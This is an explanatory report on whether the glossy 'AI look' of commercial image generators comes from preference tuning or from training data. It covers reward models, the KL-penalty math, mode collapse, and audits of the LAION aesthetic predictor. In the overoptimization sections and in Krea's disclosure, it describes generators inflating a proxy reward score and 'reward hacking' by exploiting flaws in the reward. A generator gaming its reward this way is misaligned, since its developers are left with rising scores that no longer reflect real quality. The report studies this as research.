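# Whether the glossy look of commercial image generators comes from over-optimizing for human preference

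## What the glossy look is and how image generators are trained

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known commercial ones include Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT-Image models, Google's Imagen, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. When a prompt does not specify a style, many of these generators default to a similar one, with waxy skin, saturated or uniformly bright colour, a blurred background and a tidy composition. This is the glossy look, which users also call the "AI look".

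Researchers disagree about where the glossy look comes from. One explanation is preference tuning, the stage of training in which developers adjust a generator to produce more of what human raters choose. A stronger version holds that developers have pushed this tuning too far, so that preference scores keep rising while the pictures get no better or get worse. But if most people enjoy glossy pictures, preference tuning could cause the look and still be working as developers intended. Other explanations include the training images, public taste, and the software that, after training, rewrites the prompt and controls how strongly it shapes the picture.

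### Shared traits and quirks of single models

In *Why does AI art look like that?*, an August 2024 Atlantic article, Nyce described the look as having bright saturated colours, beautiful people, dramatic lighting and surfaces that look airbrushed. Nyce also noted that the style is a default, which users can avoid by asking, for example, for a picture in the manner of Andy Warhol.

The composition is easier to describe than the mood. *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, a July 2025 blog post by Goree, analyzes a Midjourney picture of an armadillo. The animal sits in the middle third of the frame, a sharp strip of ground lies between two blurred ones, the boundaries between foreground, background and sky fall almost exactly on the thirds, and even the dirt looks clean. Photography teachers give beginners much the same rules. Goree then averaged many Midjourney images pixel by pixel, and the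 top third of the result was blue around the edges. An average of real photographs from the ImageNet collection had no such band.

Goree also compared fine detail, using plots from an earlier research dataset, and found that Midjourney's images have far less of it than photographs do, which fits their smooth, poreless surfaces. Goree's explanation is that generators of this type work by removing noise, which also removes small irregularities of texture. If that is right, some of the smoothness does not come from human preferences.

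People notice the smoothness most in skin. Users often associate waxy skin with FLUX.1, but *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" in GPT-Image-1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image as well as in FLUX.1 Pro, so it seems better to treat it as a shared trait. Many viewers can miss the trait even when it is obvious to researchers. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) includes an image with a "cinematized" look and plastic-like skin, and only 62% of participants' judgements of it were correct.

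Faces have become more uniform in other ways too. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces more idealized faces than version 2.1, with a narrower range of ages. The older version's images were worse, but the people in them varied more, including in whether women wore makeup.

The yellow cast of GPT-Image-1, the model behind ChatGPT's image feature from March 2025, is separate from the glossy look that image generators share, so an explanation of that look does not have to account for it. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) found that the model tends towards yellow, orange and warm light unless the prompt rules them out. Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling* describes a test in which the company told the model to copy existing images exactly. The copies were slightly darker in every colour channel, and blue fell most, which leaves a yellow tint.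 Freepik sells a correction tool, but the test is easy to repeat. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* calls the tint specific to ChatGPT and offers only theories about its cause, such as a large share of old paintings in the training data. OpenAI shut GPT-Image-1 down in October 2026, according to a notice from Krea, a company that offers its own and other firms' generators.

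### What researchers have measured

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,667 adults sorted portraits into real and AI-made. The real portraits were photographs, and ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 made the AI versions of the same faces. People were right 85% of the time. Afterwards they ticked the cues they had used, and 68.6% chose a painting-like appearance while 65.3% chose texture. Of the nine visual cues listed, only texture was associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points after controlling for age, sex and device. People who relied on the painting-like appearance, arguably the cue closest to the glossy look, were not clearly more accurate than people who did not.

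The same paper gives a reason to be careful with such testimony. Kim and colleagues also asked 19 AI models that can read images to judge the portraits and give a one-sentence reason each time. The models cited over-smoothness in 49.4% of their reasons. When they cited it, their accuracy was 24.4 points higher on AI-made portraits but 77.6 points lower on real photographs, so "too smooth" mostly accompanied the answer "AI", whether or not that answer was correct. Human explanations may have the same weakness, since people now know what an AI picture is supposed to look like. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a 2025 study that analysed 511 written comments on AI-made images, the frequent words were general ones such as details, texture, lighting and colours.

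Measurements support the popular description least well on colour. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) found that saturation, brightness and vibrancy are generally higher in AI images than in camera images, but some of the generators it tested, including DALL-E 2, are now old. A larger study, *CoDA* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), compared 100,000 photographs from ten public datasets with more than 60,000 generated images per model. It found that generated images concentrate on fewer colours, with sharper histogram peaks and a few dominant hues. Some of the palettes were muted. To check whether subject matter explained the differences, the researchers also made 2,000 matched pairs per generator, each with a real and a synthetic image of the same scene, and clear differences remained.

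The generators in that study included BigGAN and ProGAN, which date from before anyone tuned image models on human preferences, and their colours were concentrated in the same way. Preference tuning therefore cannot be the only source of odd colour. *Chroma Clues* (Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess, 2026) proposes another. Stable Diffusion composes an image in compressed form and then decodes it into pixels, and its developers trained the decoder with an error measure meant to imitate human vision. Uhlenbrock and colleagues added noise to photographs and found that this measure reacts much more strongly to errors in brightness than to errors in colour. Training therefore penalised the decoder only lightly for colour mistakes. A simple classifier using colour features could tell generated images from real ones with an average accuracy of 93%.

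However, a trace that a classifier can detect may not look glossy to a viewer. The pattern also does not fully carry over to paintings. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared AI imitations of paintings with works by human artists and found only modest differences in basic colour statistics. If anything, pixel values were spread slightly more evenly in the AI images (an entropy of 7.43 against 7.05), the opposite of what Jia and colleagues report for photographs.

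### How developers build a commercial generator

Companies have published little that would settle the matter. For the Atlantic article, Nyce asked OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney about the look, and none offered an explanation. Microsoft referred technical questions to OpenAI. Adobe's representatives attributed the look to the training images and to "the tastes of those who train or evaluate the images", and said that Adobe does nothing to encourage a particular aesthetic. Outside experts suggested the training data, the technology itself, feedback from users and raters, and choices by the companies as possible causes, and thought that several of these probably act together.

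Some developers have since been more open. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of a model made jointly with Krea, refers to overcoming the "oversaturated 'AI look'". In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a commercial generator stage by stage and write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. Krea has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells its model as a remedy, but the description of the training is detailed, and other companies' pipelines probably resemble it in outline.

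Developers first pretrain a base model by adding noise to captioned images and training a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a caption. Krea used billions of images at this stage and avoided selecting them for beauty, reasoning that automatic quality filters throw out images with features like deliberate motion blur.

Supervised finetuning follows, on a much smaller set of images that people have chosen for quality. Lee and colleagues say openly that its purpose is to bias the model towards attractive results. They also found it helpful against the high saturation and texture problems of earlier checkpoints, so in Krea's case some excess colour was there before preference tuning began. (Krea inserts an intermediate stage before this one, with images from selected sources, to make the transition less abrupt.)

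Preference tuning can take two forms, and Krea uses both. In direct preference optimization, developers show the generator pairs of images and train it to widen the gap in probability between the preferred image and the rejected one, compared with the generator before tuning. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a group of images for a prompt, one or more reward models score them, and training makes the high-scoring images more likely. Krea combined a reward for general aesthetics with rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors such as extra fingers.

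Distillation then trains a faster version of the generator that needs fewer steps per image. Krea treats it as optional.

When someone uses the product, a sampling method called guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image, and prompt rewriting expands a short request into the kind of long caption the model was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained their rewriting system partly on scores for the images it led to, so human preferences can also enter a product through prompt rewriting. Preference tuning and prompt rewriting therefore can't always be treated as separate causes of the glossy look.

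### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Raters usually do not give an image a mark. They see two images for the same prompt and pick one. To get from picks to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of image A and r(B) for the score of image B, both for the same prompt. The formula sets the probability that a rater picks A at

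P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every image's score would not change these probabilities. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an image and outputs the score r. Developers train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all pairs. The network can then score images that no rater has seen. PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are public reward models. Aesthetic predictors such as LAION-Aesthetics score the image without using the prompt.

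The score gap reflects how divided the raters were, but the tuned model's output may not match that division. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a glossy portrait and 40% a plain one, and the base model produces each half the time. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning commonly maximizes the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimum multiplies each image's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the image's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 1, the tuned model makes glossy portraits 60% of the time, which matches the vote. If β is 0.1, the same ratings lead it to make them about 98% of the time.

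### What overoptimization means

Developers optimize a reward score because it is quick to compute. The score is a proxy for a gold standard, usually the judgement of people looking at the images. Early in tuning, the two tend to rise together. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy keeps rising after the gold standard has levelled off or started to fall. To show this, a researcher needs to measure both at several points in tuning. A glossy picture with a high reward score is not evidence of overoptimization, because people may like the picture as much as the score implies.

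The definition also depends on which human judgement serves as the gold standard. Critics of preference tuning often conflate three claims that differ in which judgement they use.

One claim is that the reward model mispredicts what its raters prefer. Ye and colleagues write that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images and PickScore to purple ones, though they mention this as background and do not test it. If raters don't prefer those colours, tuning on these scores shifts the colours without making the images more appealing to them. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) names another possible bias in its title, but that one is harder to classify because raters may themselves prefer attractive faces, in which case the scores would be accurate. Researchers can check by showing people pairs of images that differ in the suspected trait and little else.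 Where the claim holds, a more accurate reward model would fix the problem.

The reward model may also be right about what the majority prefers, while tuning removes everything else, as in the example of the portraits. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Lee and colleagues saw it in their prompt-rewriting system, which could settle on a single safe, high-scoring style. They added a reward for variety within each group of images, but when its weight became too small, the results quickly grew more alike again. A better reward model would not solve this problem. The usual test would not reveal it either, because each glossy picture could still win its comparisons. Someone would have to look at many outputs together to notice it.

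The remaining claim is that raters' quick choices are not what users want, even if the reward model predicts those choices perfectly. A rater compares two pictures, often for a prompt somebody else wrote, while a user has a purpose and may want a picture that passes for an ordinary photograph. Ye and colleagues point out that a candid snapshot can be highly realistic and still score low because it lacks aesthetic appeal. In their results, FLUX.1-dev, a public version of FLUX.1, scored 13.58 on HPSv3 but beat real photographs for realism in only 12.6% of comparisons. FLUX.1 Krea, the version meant to avoid the glossy look, scored lower, at 12.50, but beat real photographs in 37.6%. The two models had almost equal PickScore results, so not every reward model penalized the plainer style, and AI models rather than people judged the realism. Preference scores and realism can therefore diverge,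 but these results don't show how many users want realism. Finding that out would require watching people work on their own prompts and seeing which images they keep.

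## The case that preference tuning causes the look

Krea released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025, along with an essay in which it argued that AI images look alike because developers concentrate on measurable skills such as rendering text, rely on the same few aesthetic predictors, and tune their generators on the pooled preferences of many people. Krea's objection to pooling is the best-known argument that preference tuning causes the glossy look. Drew Breunig, who blogs about AI, quotes the essay at length in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025).

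### Krea's argument about pooled taste

Krea accepts pooling data for skills that have a right answer, because large and varied data helps a generator draw hands correctly or follow a prompt. For aesthetics, its essay says it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". It gives the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a generator to please either of them, but merging their ratings gives a preference that is "not biased enough to make either party happy". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the essay, says mixing tastes results in simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a collapse in colour grading. These overlap heavily with the glossy look.

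The example doesn't explain why merging the two tastes should produce bland pictures. The generator could instead make fashion photographs half the time and drawings the other half. It would settle on a compromise only if there were a third kind of picture that few people mind.

Suppose half the raters love fashion photographs, half love minimalist drawings, and the generator can also make a glossy portrait that is nobody's favourite. Each rater picks their favourite style over the portrait 73% of the time, but picks the portrait over the other group's style 95% of the time. When the developer pools the votes, the portrait beats both the photograph and the drawing in 61% of comparisons (the average of 27% and 95%), so it gets the highest score. If raters picked the portrait over the other group's style only 73% of the time, it would win half its comparisons and all three styles would score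 the same.

In this example, pooling favours the compromise only because people dislike each other's styles more strongly than they love their own. That seems plausible for quick side-by-side choices, but someone would have to measure it in raters. *Position* (2025) objects more broadly that developers assume one universal standard of beauty, when an average preference exists "merely in a statistical sense".

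### Gwern Branwen's argument about mode collapse

The writer Gwern Branwen also blames preference tuning, but for making the output less varied. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, describes a severe loss of diversity in both text and images after preference tuning, and gives "the Midjourney look" as an example. On this account, developers tolerate the loss because tuning greatly improves the default output and the lost variety isn't noticeable in any single picture.

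Gwern applied the argument to particular images in the comments on the LessWrong post *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts*. Another commenter had compared DALL-E 3 with an unnamed earlier model once used in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The earlier model made more visual errors, such as extra limbs, but the commenter much preferred its style and guessed that the style had suffered when OpenAI trained for something else, such as following prompts. Gwern replied that much of the difference was probably "just mode collapse from simple preference learning optimization". In each comparison, Gwern saw one daring picture that a rater might reject and one that was bland and colourful. Much of the apparent progress would then be an illusion, because the generator had only narrowed its output to "a few well-rated points".

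In support, Gwern quoted a research finding that newer generators are more realistic and consistent than older ones but less diverse, a pattern that mode collapse would produce. However, successive generators usually differ in training data and captions as well as tuning, so comparing them can't show which change was responsible.

Krea and Gwern blame the same stage of training for nearly opposite faults. Krea thinks pooled ratings give a generator too little direction. The notes on Krea's essay describe everything after pretraining as "all about mode collapsing" and recommend collapsing towards a clear artistic taste. By Gwern's reasoning, that would replace one narrow style with another.

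They agree more about the remedy, since both prefer the taste of particular people to an average. Midjourney lets users rate images and then adapts its output to their choices. After 5,445 ratings, Gwern found that this helped counter the "mode-collapsed" Midjourney look, with its many colours and single centred figures. If pooled preferences produced the default style, one person's ratings should move the output away from it, as they apparently did here. But this is one user's impression, and personalization could probably shift the style even if something else had caused it.

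### How a small majority can take over the output

Both arguments need some way for a mild preference to become an almost universal style. The trade-off between the average score and the penalty β provides one. Written out for a given prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the generator makes image y before tuning, π(y) is the probability afterwards and r(y) is the image's score. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if tuning changes nothing and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones.

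*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best probabilities are. They must add up to 1, so the proof adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce that. Setting the derivative for each image to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

It follows that log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every image. Taking exponentials gives the multiplication rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

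π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose that only 10% of a base model's portraits are glossy, rather than half, and that the glossy ones still win 60% of votes against the natural ones. That win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The odds of a glossy portrait start at 1 to 9, and tuning multiplies them by e^(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β at 1, the multiplier is 1.5 and the glossy share rises to 14%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58 and the share is about 86%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is about 3,300 and the share is over 99%.

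The reward model correctly predicts the majority's preference each time, yet at the weakest penalty the output contains almost no natural portraits, even though they won 40% of the votes. A β of about 0.156 would make 60% of the portraits glossy, but this would match the votes only by coincidence, because the β needed for that share depends on how common glossy portraits were before tuning.

When the penalty is weak, the starting share matters little. If only 1% of the base model's portraits were glossy, tuning with a β of 0.05 would still raise that share to 97%. The look could therefore come to dominate a generator's output even if it was rare in the training images. But because tuning multiplies existing probabilities in this formula, it can make the look common only if the base model has already learned from its training data to produce it at least occasionally.

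Some researchers regard this narrowing as a property of the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, the objective leads to a loss of diversity "by construction", whichever algorithm developers use. They tested their remedy, which rescales the rewards, on language models and models that generate chemical structures, so their experiments don't directly concern pictures.

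*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty merely opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If a developer used the vote shares of 60% and 40% as rewards, the tuned generator would make glossy portraits 60% of the time. A generator can therefore learn from majority preferences without losing the style the minority prefers, depending on what it is trained to maximize.

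### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the result of tuning run to completion, but training usually stops well before that. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a research paper on tuning image generators, reports a β of 0.01 for making images from text and 0.02 for editing them. Its reward is binary. If the two values are 0 and 1, the optimum at β = 0.01 would multiply the odds of a successful image by e^100, a number with 44 digits. The paper presents the penalty that β controls as a protection against mode collapse, which would make little sense if training came close to the optimum. The result therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as β.

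The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Ye and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev scored 1.08 points higher than FLUX.1 Krea on HPSv3. With β at 0.1, a gap of that size would multiply the odds by about 49,000. Scores on HPS-v2.1, a version of HPSv2, differ by far less. In one experiment, tuning raised the average from 0.310 to 0.361, a gap that would multiply the odds by only about 1.7 at the same β. Because the same β can restrain tuning weakly with one reward model and strongly with another, a developer who published β alone would reveal little.

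Direct preference optimization can also depart from the formula in practice. Lee and colleagues observed that their generator often became less likely to produce either image in a pair, with the probability of the rejected one falling faster. This widened the gap between the two, as the training objective required, but the generator drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining. They modified the method to reduce this drift. It had produced high-frequency artifacts (unwanted fine detail), which are almost the opposite of waxy skin, so a failure of preference tuning does not necessarily look glossy.

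### What happened when researchers tuned FLUX further

A more direct test is to tune a generator on a reward and measure how varied its images are afterwards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with FLUX.1-dev and the HPS-v2.1 reward in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 each for particular faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones, and measured how much of the requested variety appeared.

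The results below cover three existing tuning methods, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO, and the researchers' own method, D²-Align. The researchers added a second reward to one version of Flow-GRPO, from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt. In the two right-hand columns, higher numbers mean more variety.

| Generator | HPS-v2.1 score | Range of styles | Range of photographic tones |
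|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward score most and greatly reduced variety. Flow-GRPO kept only about a quarter of the original range of styles. In Chen and colleagues' examples, both methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts about different people, and defaulted to one look when a prompt asked for "low key" or "black and white" pictures. This is good evidence that preference tuning can make an image generator's output much more uniform.

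It is weaker evidence for Gwern's explanation of why that happens. Flow-GRPO with CLIP and D²-Align reached the same HPS-v2.1 score, 0.343, but D²-Align had almost twice the range of styles, so the collapse can't depend only on how far a developer pushes the score. D²-Align alters the reward to counteract what Chen and colleagues consider a bias of HPS-v2.1 towards smooth, glossy images. They think such biases are a primary cause of the collapse. But in the worked example with portraits, the output narrows even though the reward model has no bias. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would take a similar experiment with a reward model known to be accurate.

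The experiment also began with FLUX.1-dev, a generator that users already associated with waxy skin, so it shows what additional tuning does to that model but not how the model got its look. A low score for range of styles doesn't show that images are glossy either, because a generator that produced only grainy black-and-white snapshots could score just as badly.

### What developers disclose about their own tuning

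This mechanism can explain commercial images only if companies tune their generators on rewards that favour attractive pictures. Gwern says "esthetic tuning" is something "everyone does now". ByteDance and Krea have published enough detail to check whether they do.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance tuned Seedream 3.0, its commercial image generator. The reward model compares two images for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether one is better than the other. ByteDance built reward models of several sizes. Tuning with the largest, which has 26 billion parameters, raised Seedream's score from 74.1 to 84.8 on a test in which people checked whether the images contained what the prompts described. The same approach raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 67.0 to 73.6.

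ByteDance has tuned a commercial generator on a learned reward, but that reward mainly measured how well images matched the prompt. The instructions printed in *RewardDance* direct the reward model to consider objects, text, style and surroundings, and Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work. The reward may still have reflected general appeal. The largest reward model matched human choices in 80.9% of pairs from public preference collections, where raters may well have favoured the prettier picture. This could have produced the look indirectly, but the paper does not test for it.

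The same experiments suggest that the quality of the reward model affects how much a generator's output narrows. With the smaller reward models, the scores of Seedream's images became almost uniform late in training, which Wu and colleagues interpret as mode collapse. With the largest, the scores kept varying, and Wu and colleagues conclude that large reward models preserve diversity. But varied scores don't guarantee varied styles, because this reward would also give different scores to equally glossy pictures that contained different numbers of the requested objects.

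Krea's disclosure is closer to what the argument requires. Lee and colleagues write that they trained their general aesthetic reward on preferences collected during the earlier round of preference tuning. All the human ratings for that round came from people inside the company who knew the model's strengths and quirks. Lee and colleagues also say they adjusted the rewards and the data to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. They do not say how strong the tuning was, so nobody outside Krea can apply the formula to its model.

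The clearer example of a company tuning on an aesthetic reward is Krea, which says its images avoid the glossy look. If Krea is right, aesthetic rewards are not enough to produce the look, and much depends on whose taste they represent. That fits Krea's argument about pooled taste better than a general objection to preference tuning.

Krea still competes for pooled votes. Lee and colleagues advertise a place in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks generators by the choices of many users. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea matched closed generators such as its own FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. If pooled raters strongly favoured gloss, a plainer model should have done poorly in these comparisons. The results therefore give some reason to doubt that the 60% majority assumed in the worked example holds everywhere. However, the generators also differ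 in ways unrelated to gloss.

### Could the look have another cause?

The mechanism shows only that preference tuning could produce the look. Krea's account can't establish that it did, partly because Krea sells a rival product. Black Forest Labs is a somewhat better source on whether the problem exists, since its own FLUX.1 was a frequent target of complaints. It calls oversaturated textures "a known issue in text-to-image generation", but that description doesn't identify the cause. In Krea's own training, saturation was already high before preference tuning began.

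Breunig compared OpenAI's image generator with FLUX.1 Krea by giving both the same description of a photograph, written by a language model. For a portrait of Breunig, OpenAI's version had shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background, while Krea's looked more natural. But the description included "a soft bokeh effect", meaning a blurred background, and a "warm and inviting atmosphere", so OpenAI's generator may partly have been following the description more literally. The two systems also differ in much more than their preference tuning.

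Gwern has proposed a better-designed version of this test. Someone would take older AI images whose style people liked, ask a current generator with a built-in language model to describe them, and have it make new images from its own descriptions. If it could recreate the old style, the fault would lie in how people write prompts. If it couldn't, Gwern would suspect mode collapse, especially from aesthetic tuning. Success would show that the style is still available, but failure would be harder to interpret. The descriptions might miss what made the old images appealing, the newer generator might have learned from different pictures, or supervised finetuning might have removed the style. To isolate preference tuning, a researcher would need to give the same prompts to the same generator immediately before and after that stage.

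Even that comparison could miss some of the influence of preference tuning, because the look can spread from one generator to another through training data. Gwern argues that text models that never went through preference tuning can pick up ChatGPT's style by training on its output. The same could happen with images. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in the training data biases a generator's output, because such images are easier to learn, and they built classifiers to filter them out. Without such filtering, a base model could produce glossy images before any preference tuning of its own, and some of that gloss might have come from the preference tuning of an earlier generator.

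## The case that the look comes from the training data

Preference tuning can only amplify what a base model already does, so at least some of the glossy look must come from the training images, and most of it could. Developers often discard images that an aesthetic predictor scores poorly, finetune on a small set of striking pictures, and gather images from a web that now includes other generators' output. Each of these practices could make a generator's images glossy even if its developer never collected ratings of them.

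### What the LAION-Aesthetics predictor favours

The non-profit LAION collected 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. Its aesthetic predictor estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Stability AI pretrained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. Only about 625,000 of these images, or one in 1,900, score 6.5 or more. Researchers often finetune generators on this smaller set and treat 6.5 as the threshold for high quality.

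Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* by comparing images it scored above and below 6.5. They used the 1.2 billion LAION images, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose art is mostly Western and modern.

Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6.5 changed where the LAION images came from. At 4.5, the 25 most common websites supplied about 36% of the images, and most of those sites were online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. At 6.5, the top 25 supplied about 52%. Thirteen sites were on both lists, and the other twelve in the 6.5 list were mainly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, and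 those whose captions mentioned men were less likely.

The predictor also has clear tastes in painting, as these WikiArt results show.

| Style | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 0.1% |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0% |

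Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of the 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 107 by Andy Warhol did.

Taylor and colleagues did not measure colour, smoothness or background blur, so their audit can't show that the predictor rewards gloss. They think the predictor's score is best described as a measure of photorealism. Some of their results count against a simple preference for gloss. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have a slightly higher median score than realist ones. Of the 177 museum images that scored at least 6.5, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, which rely on flat colour and outlines, and only 15 were photographs.

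The direct evidence about gloss comes from Krea, in a passage that Breunig quotes in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*. Krea reports that the predictor strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The last three are traits of the glossy look. Krea considers such predictors useful for discarding bad images but objects to relying on them to find good ones. The passage gives no measurements, and the audit independently supports only the claim about women.

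### Whose ratings trained the predictor

Schuhmann trained the predictor on ratings of 428,632 images. About 60% of these were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language website for photography competitions, where members had rated each one about 210 times on average between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-made images, which 294 enthusiasts had rated, usually once per image. The remaining 6%, rated by 18 volunteers, came from a collection meant to help the predictor judge images containing text. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found, Schuhmann explains that the weight given to each collection was based on "subjective taste".

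Competition voters in the 2000s may well have rewarded vivid colour and shallow focus, but the audit doesn't test this. There is better evidence that the training method penalized unusual pictures. The researchers who first collected the DPChallenge ratings found that the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example in technique. Schuhmann trained the predictor on average ratings, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half disliked counted as mediocre. This resembles Krea's complaint about pooled taste, but here the pooling happened before any generator was trained on the images.

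### How strictly developers filter

A predictor's biases matter only if developers set a high threshold. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, discarded images scoring below 4.5 on the LAION predictor when it built its generator LongCat-Image, according to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025). Abstract paintings, a genre the predictor tends to score low, had a median of 4.94 in the audit, so more than half would have passed. Seventeen of the Metropolitan Museum's 19 departments also had medians above 4.5. A threshold of 4.5 probably removes many poor images without imposing much of a style, whereas a threshold of 6.5 would remove every abstract painting in WikiArt.

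Other developers disclose less about their thresholds. *HiDream-I1* (2025) describes discarding images that scored below a cutoff on a LAION aesthetic model, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a similar filter, meant to preserve a range of styles, for a later generator in the series. Tencent built its own aesthetics model for HunyuanImage 3.0. Krea applied aesthetic filters only in the later, higher-resolution part of pretraining, and Lee and colleagues write that they used the scores to drop extremely poor images and never to show the model high-scoring images more often.

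Filters that don't select for beauty might matter as much. Alibaba's filters for Qwen-Image discard pictures with overly complex textures, which *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) associates with noise. Such a filter could also remove film grain and rough skin. It is plausible, but untested, that this contributes to the oily, overly smooth faces that Ye and colleagues noticed in Qwen-Image and other generators. Tencent's filters, described in *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), should counteract the glossy look in one respect, because they remove oversaturated images.

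The balance between photographs and other pictures can have a similar effect. Meituan found that including many illustrations, cartoons and anime images early in pretraining biases a generator towards simplified visual patterns and makes its photographs less realistic. It therefore kept artistic images to about 0.5% of the pretraining data and raised the share to 2.5% only in the next stage. If Meituan is right, LAION's stricter selection may encourage smooth surfaces because it draws more heavily on sites like DeviantArt, regardless of which photographs the predictor scores highly.

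The obvious experiment is to train the same generator on filtered and unfiltered data. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes one such comparison, with a small early version of the model and a filter based on simple properties such as brightness and aspect ratio. Filtering lowered the benchmark results, and the score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers left the filter out, but they didn't measure gloss. Repeating the comparison with an aesthetic predictor as the filter, and measuring saturation, texture and blur, would show how much of the look filtering can cause.

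### Finetuning on a few striking pictures

Filtering changes which of several billion images a generator learns from, but a much smaller set can have a larger effect if it comes last in training. Dai, Hou and colleagues at Meta (2023) showed this with a generator called Emu, which they pretrained on 1.1 billion images and then finetuned on only 2,000.

The selection began with billions of candidate images. Automatic filters, including one based on an aesthetic score, reduced the pool to a few hundred million, and further filters, which took account of how many likes an image had received, reduced it to 200,000. Annotators then cut it to 20,000, and specialists who knew photography chose the final 2,000. The guidelines asked for dynamic lighting, "vibrant colors and strong color contrast", a sense of depth, an uncluttered background, and compositions that follow principles such as the rule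 of thirds. They advised against monochrome pictures.

These instructions describe most of the glossy look, including the rule-of-thirds composition that Goree found in Midjourney's armadillo image, but they don't explain the waxy skin in portraits. Under the guidelines, detail in the foreground subject is extremely important, so annotators who followed them should have rejected portraits with no visible pores.

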